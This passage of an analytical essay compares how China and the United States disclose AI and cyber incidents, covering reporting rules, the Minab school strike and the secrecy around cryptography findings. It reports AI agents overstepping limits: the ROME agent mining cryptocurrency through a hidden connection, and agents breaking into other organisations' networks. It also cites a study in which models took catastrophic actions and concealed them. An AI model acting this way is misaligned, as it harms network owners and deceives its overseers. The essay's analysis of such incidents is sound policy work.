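China's main rules on reporting computer incidents, the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, took effect on November 1, 2025. China Law Library provides an English text. The table shows the deadline for each report, counted from when the company or agency running the network learns of an incident.

| Who runs the network | First report to an authority | Passed to national authorities, if grave | Total |
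|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Central government bodies | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Everyone else, probably including most AI companies | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |

The report must describe the systems affected, the harm so far, the likely cause, possible attackers and the flaws they used. A company that doesn't know all this can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. After resolving the incident, a company has 30 days to send a full analysis of the causes, the damage and who was responsible. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to send a report of a few lines and doesn't require a follow-up.

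Companies that report late, leave things out or lie face heavier penalties if serious harm results. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape punishment, according to the regulator's explanation in Huanqiu (2025), a Chinese news site. This gives companies some reason to look for incidents, which California's law does not do.

The rules apply only to large incidents. A leak of personal data, for example, must affect more than a million people, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules* puts the threshold for the most serious class of incident at 100 million people. An incident can also fall into that class if a hacked government or news website spreads illegal content that gets a million views. Regulators therefore treat the spread of forbidden information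 as a serious harm in itself, alongside power cuts and stolen data.

The definition of an incident covers harm to networks or data from human actions, attacks, faulty software and several other causes. It does not require a human attacker, so it could include a break-in by an AI agent. But the duty to report seems to apply to the organisation whose network is harmed. A developer whose agent damages someone else's network may not have to report it, and the victim cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.

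None of these reports has to reach the public. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (CSET translation, 2026) requires companies to tell users about security flaws in their products. Anyone who publishes information about flaws, attacks or intrusions must follow state rules. The law also requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs would help an investigator work out what an agent had connected to, but they would not include its reasoning.

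The same law gives everyone the right to report dangers to the authorities, who must keep the person's identity secret. Kelley said in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections". That is too sweeping as a description of the law, but it may be fair for whistleblowers who go to the press. SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to the press either, although an American reporter can usually publish what they say.

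### Software flaws and the AI framework

A newly discovered flaw in a product, like those OpenAI's agents used in Artifactory, falls under separate rules that three Chinese agencies issued in July 2021. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) note in *Sleight of hand* that analysts worried about the rules before they took effect that September. The product's maker must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The law firm Garrigues adds that the maker must also repair the flaw and tell users how to protect themselves. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* reports that nobody may give details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer.

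The state may exploit a reported flaw before anyone repairs it. The USCC, a commission that advises the U.S. Congress, concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that China's Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The U.S. government, as a rival, has an interest in making this accusation, but under the rules Chinese officials do learn of flaws before foreign users do.

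Chinese officials have also enforced their demand to be told early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used all over the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The warning allowed the foundation to start on a repair that protected users everywhere, including in China. But China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well.

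China published a framework specifically for AI, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that experts from government bodies, universities and companies wrote it under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The non-binding framework covers nearly 30 risks, including loss of human control over advanced AI. It recommends that people keep the final say at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also calls for countries to share information about new AI threats.

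Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn parts of the framework into binding standards faster than the United States would. But they note that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre and one of the two bodies that published the framework, already receives reports of cybersecurity incidents, so China could fairly easily extend that reporting system to cover AI agents.

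### Whether the state learns sooner than in the United States

If the reporting rules are followed, the Chinese government should learn of a large, recognisable cyberattack much sooner than a US state government would. Chinese regulators also receive an analysis of the causes, whereas California had to subpoena OpenAI for details and then sue.

This advantage is smaller for the incidents that AI agents caused in 2026, because few of them did enough damage to require a report under the Chinese rules. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face had involved two Chinese companies, and the agents had opened five customer datasets, the companies may not have had to report it. A four-hour deadline also has no effect until somebody recognises the incident, and OpenAI took weeks to do so and Anthropic took months.

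Local officials could delay the news further, as they have with accident reports. To prevent this, the new rules also set deadlines for officials and hold them accountable if they miss one. It is too early to know whether this works, and the government may not publish the figures that would show it.

The United States and China differ more clearly in what the public learns. Nobody in the United States could legally have stopped Hugging Face from announcing the breach, the researchers from publishing the German wiki messages, or Reuters from reporting what OpenAI officials knew. In China, the authorities could have blocked or deleted all three disclosures. What the public learns there depends much more on whether a company wants to disclose an incident and whether officials object.

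### The ROME agent

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba disclosed an incident about half a year before OpenAI's announcement. At the end of December 2025, they posted *Let It Flow*, a technical paper about an AI agent called ROME. In a section on safety, they wrote that security alerts from Alibaba's cloud service had revealed suspicious traffic from their training servers.

The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning, so they compared the alert times with the training records. The flagged traffic coincided with times when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been told to do either. The researchers described the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

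This incident was serious if loss of control alone is enough to make it so, although it had no known outside victim. It was also a useful warning, because in July 2026 OpenAI's responders likewise mistook their agents' activity for a conventional security fault.

The developer's own researchers disclosed the ROME incident in a paper, and there is no sign that anyone censored it. The paper stayed online, and journalists around the world reported on it in March 2026. It does not date the incident, so outsiders cannot work out how long disclosure took. It does not mention any report to the authorities, and the damage was probably too small to require one.

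The researchers had a professional reason to publish the incident, because it helped explain why they had added safety training. They might not have been so open if ROME had broken into another company or a government office. A Chinese lab did publish an embarrassing incident, which Drexel and Kelley's account would not lead one to expect, but the incident was fairly harmless.

### The assisted-driving crash of 2025

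On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. The car was in assisted-driving mode, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to take over. It was approaching roadworks that closed part of the road. The OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025), a computer-written summary of press coverage, reports that the system detected the closure and warned the driver, who took control too late.

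Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's records on April 1, after people had begun discussing the crash online. The timeline showed that the driver had only a few seconds to react. Xiaomi may have had little choice but to disclose the crash, since it had happened on a public road and bereaved families were asking questions. But only the company had the full record of what its software had done, so outsiders depended on it for the most important facts, as they had with Cruise in San Francisco.

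Regulators responded quite quickly. In April the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate in their advertising what assisted driving could do, and tightened its control of software updates. In December it allowed two carmakers to proceed with more automated cars, under strict limits on where the cars could drive. The OECD's summary describes this as a delay to mass-production plans.

The press in China and abroad covered the crash widely. The OECD's summary mentions no censorship, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because foreign news rarely reports deleted posts. Still, the main facts came out within days, and the government restricted its car industry after the fatal crash despite being keen to promote it. This response was stronger than Drexel and Kelley's account of Chinese accountability would lead one to expect.

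### Official warnings and the meaning of silence

Chinese leaders have warned about AI in public several times. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the country's seven top officials, called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that officials rarely use the term and that in finance its use has tended to come before government action. In February 2025, a revised national emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor. In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control ("losing control") if governments were slow to regulate, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*.

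The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the way China's AI experts discussed safety had changed significantly over two years. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to test their models for dangers and allow more outside oversight. In a paper listed by Concordia AI, researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions ran 14,400 simulations of crises such as wars on 12 leading models. Many of the models chose a catastrophic action and then tried to conceal it.

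All this is good evidence that China does not ignore the risk, but much weaker evidence that it would disclose an incident. A real incident could have victims and embarrass a ministry or company, unlike a speech about humanity losing control or a simulation. The companies' promises are also voluntary. Kelley suspected in 2023 that some of China's support for international standards was for show. The emergency plan makes that harder to believe now, because it is mainly an instruction to China's own officials.

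The small number of known Chinese incidents isn't proof of a cover-up, and critics who treat it as proof make the opposite mistake. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability *h* that a Chinese developer had a serious incident last year, and a probability *d* that the public would have heard about it if it happened. If the public hears of none, the probability that there was an incident becomes *h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

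If *h* is 50% and *d* is 90%, as in a very open country, silence lowers the estimate to about 9%. If *d* is only 10%, the estimate falls only to 47%. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from a secretive country's silence, but that silence never makes an incident more likely. Anyone who claims that China is hiding serious AI incidents needs other evidence, such as a victim, a leak or traces left by an agent.

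### What other governments could detect or learn from China

Drexel and Kelley want the United States to watch for safety problems in advanced AI labs abroad, as it has done with China's biological labs, nuclear reactors and space operations. AI is harder to observe from abroad. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, whereas nobody can count algorithms or easily discover everything an algorithm can do. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether an AI agent running there has disobeyed its developer.

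Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, so foreign researchers can test them for reckless behaviour without asking permission. They cannot do this with OpenAI's withdrawn prototype. However, testing a finished model would not reveal what happened during training, and some Chinese systems remain private.

Governments could also agree to tell each other about serious AI incidents. After Chernobyl, countries signed a convention in 1986 that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. After SARS, they revised the International Health Regulations, which require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. China belongs to both agreements, but there is no comparable treaty for AI.

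COVID-19 showed the limits of such a duty. The WHO's office in China first learned of the outbreak on December 31, 2019, from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. The regulations allowed the WHO to act on such sources and ask the government to confirm them, and it did. But it could not make officials reveal how the disease was spreading. An agreement on AI incidents would probably need a similar right to ask questions, because a state that has to report only the incidents it judges serious can avoid reporting most of them by judging them minor.

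It is also unclear which Chinese body would take a call about an AI incident. In February 2025, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect its handling of domestic challenges and geopolitical tensions to affect discussions of frontier AI risks in China and abroad. But Concordia AI found the association's relationship with the government unclear. CNCERT has more experience with urgent technical warnings, though it reports to the internet regulator and may not be free to share them.

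China's rules on software flaws could also limit whom a company can warn abroad. If a Chinese company's agent escaped through an unknown flaw in an American product, the company could tell the manufacturer, as OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory. But it apparently could not send the details to a foreign government or to other organisations abroad that used the product.

Rivalry gives both sides a reason to keep quiet about AI incidents. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues that shared warnings have failed to produce cooperation because defining AI risk has become part of the competition. If so, each government may expect the other to use an honest report against it, for example as an argument for export controls. A government is most likely to report an incident when it thinks foreigners will find out anyway, which with AI usually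 means that an agent has damaged something abroad. The first to know might well be a company that sees the agent's activity in its own logs but doesn't know whose agent it was.

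## Secrecy in the United States: the Minab school strike and the cryptography findings

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military had used Maven, an AI-enabled system, to help choose its targets. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings, and most of what is known about AI's part in the strike came from anonymous officials.

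### The strike and the Maven system

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall had appeared between the school and the base by 2016. The school had its own website.

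The strike killed 156 people: 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Other counts differ a little, and some include 123 or more children.

The data company Palantir makes Maven. It combines more than 150 sources of information, such as satellite images and intelligence records, and helps staff find and rank targets. Several AI tools run inside Maven, including Anthropic's Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

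### What officials say went wrong

The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. In interviews with Bloomberg, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation described many small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

The military's main intelligence database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database, so the warning never reached the people preparing the strike. The school was among the possible targets entered into Maven, which listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in minutes.

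Some personnel at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed targets in recent years, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers by roughly 90%. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and no specialist reviewed the school.

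The analyst's 2019 note was a warning sign that didn't reach the people who needed it, as happened with the warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. The strike also fits Maas's expectation that AI accidents would be a particular problem in warfare. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of mistake.

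### What is not established about AI's part

Several people have made claims that the evidence doesn't support. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public database of incidents, states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. Nobody has shown this. The entry's explanation discusses Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon instead of the error, and concludes that no direct harm had occurred.

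The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. It is also unknown whether Claude processed any information about the school, or how closely a person checked the target before approving it.

Former military officials blamed the strike on humans, who had let the data go out of date. This is compatible with the finding that staff relied too much on AI. If staff trusted Maven to do a check it was not built to do, the mistake was human, but they might not have made it without Maven. Whether the strike was an AI incident, meaning that an AI system caused grave harm, therefore depends partly on details that only the Pentagon has.

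Palantir denies that it had to vouch for the data in Maven or spot faulty intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* also reports Palantir's position. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. Palantir may well be right, but outsiders can't check because the evidence is classified. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and it has already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that Palantir could have offered such a check sooner if the military had asked for one, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

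### How each fact became public

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike. Reuters first reported on March 5 that the United States was likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises a later CNN report. The table lists the main disclosures.

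| Date (2026) | What the public learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 5 | US forces were probably responsible | Reuters, on an initial military investigation |
| By March 5 | The military was using Claude in the war | Two unnamed people |
| March | The target's coordinates came from outdated intelligence | CNN, citing people briefed on early findings |
| May | Centcom's commander linked the damage to a US strike | Testimony to the House of Representatives |
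| June | An analyst had noticed changes to the site in 2019 | Bloomberg |
| June 10 | Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether Claude was involved | Interview with Bloomberg |
| July | The military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike | CNN |
| September | Staff had relied too much on Maven | Bloomberg, citing officials in the investigation |
| September | There were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime | UN fact-finding mission |
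| October 15 | The Pentagon planned to hold back its report until after the midterm elections | Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources |

The May testimony of Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, was the only one of these disclosures that was an official American statement on the record. It did not settle the government's position. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, and two months after the testimony, Trump told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

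The press quickly established who fired the missiles because they left physical evidence and a destroyed building. The press took nearly seven months to report how staff had used Maven because the evidence of that use was inside the military.

### The unpublished report

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. On March 10, a White House spokesperson said it would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). Cooper, whose command had carried out the strike, ordered the investigation and promised Congress he would be transparent.

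Officials say the report has been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers told some staff in October to expect no release before the November 3 elections, although nobody had made a final decision. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The report was still unpublished more than three weeks after the elections, so the vote may not have been the only reason for the delay.

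Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he did so. The House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon give the final report to a House committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by calling the investigation unfinished, and the committee would not have to publish the report. In early December lawmakers were still arguing over the bill, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

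The Pentagon has legitimate reasons to keep parts of the report secret. The conflict with Iran continues, and a full account might reveal intelligence sources or show Iran how to mislead Maven, but the Pentagon can redact those passages. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages on an Iranian attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike. The Army did not publish that report either, but in November it briefed the soldiers' families, who had many complaints about its findings. The families in Minab have received no comparable briefing. Even Britain's government, which kept the full Windscale report secret for 30 years, published a summary within about a month.

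The public would probably have heard much less if the strike had failed. CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had wrongly led the United States to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Forces were already moving to make the ship submit to an inspection when the mistake came to light, and one source thought it could have started a war. *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, a summary of O'Connor's article by the Iranian news agency ABNA, mentions the case. There were no victims or wreckage for reporters to investigate, so the public could only learn of the mistake from someone inside the government.

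### Why a supplier may not know

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike. "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used", he told Bloomberg (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*).

This is plausible because reading classified material requires both a security clearance and a reason to see that particular material. If a model runs on a military network, users' questions and the model's answers can stay there, and the company that built the model has no right to see them. People who have access cannot legally share the details with colleagues who don't. Palantir employees with high-level clearances maintain the software at Centcom's headquarters, so some of them may know more about Minab than the company can say.

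Anthropic searched its own test records in July and found signs of Claude's break-ins within a day, but it cannot do the same for Minab. If Claude did misjudge the school, Anthropic would not know what to correct, and the same fault might remain in the models it sells to other customers. The company's relations with the Pentagon were also poor. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

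Amodei also said he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. He may have been relying on the military's general rule, since Cooper has also said that people make the final decisions. But a person can approve a target without the time or information to notice that it is a school. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about military AI, fears that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". The Pentagon's records might show how much the person who approved the Minab target checked it. Amnesty has asked for the investigation to cover this use of AI.

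### The cryptography findings

Secrecy is much easier to defend in the case of the cryptography findings. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings within their companies and did not publish their methods, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*.

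Two days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects and breaks codes, had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) explains that any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The companies appear to be continuing their tests, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They defended this in their statement by citing the prominent cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". The research can continue, as she argues it should, without anyone publishing a working attack.

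The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software update cannot simply repair them. Organisations have to switch to newer standards based on different mathematics, which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do by mid-2027. A published method might help someone attack systems that still use the old cryptography. The companies do not seem to withhold such findings routinely. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other weaknesses in detail, because they did not affect any system in use.

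An attacker could directly use a description of the cryptographic weakness, but not the fact that Centcom attacked a school because of an old database entry. The companies and governments also announced that the weakness existed and what people should do about it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, a senior British cybersecurity official, confirming that the discovery was new and valid without revealing how it worked. The Pentagon could likewise confirm that it hit the school and explain what part AI played, while withholding anything that would help Iran fool Maven.

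The case for secrecy about cryptography still depends on trusting the people who hold the secret. Outsiders cannot check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. The NSA might also want to exploit the weaknesses, much as critics suspect China's security ministry of doing with reported software flaws. However, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that on December 2 the agency publicly urged organisations to change their cryptography, sooner than the companies had expected. If the NSA mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses, it would have had good reason to wait.

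VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He found no clear reason why the government keeps these reviews secret. It could reveal how many models it has stopped, and in general terms why, without giving anyone a method of attack.
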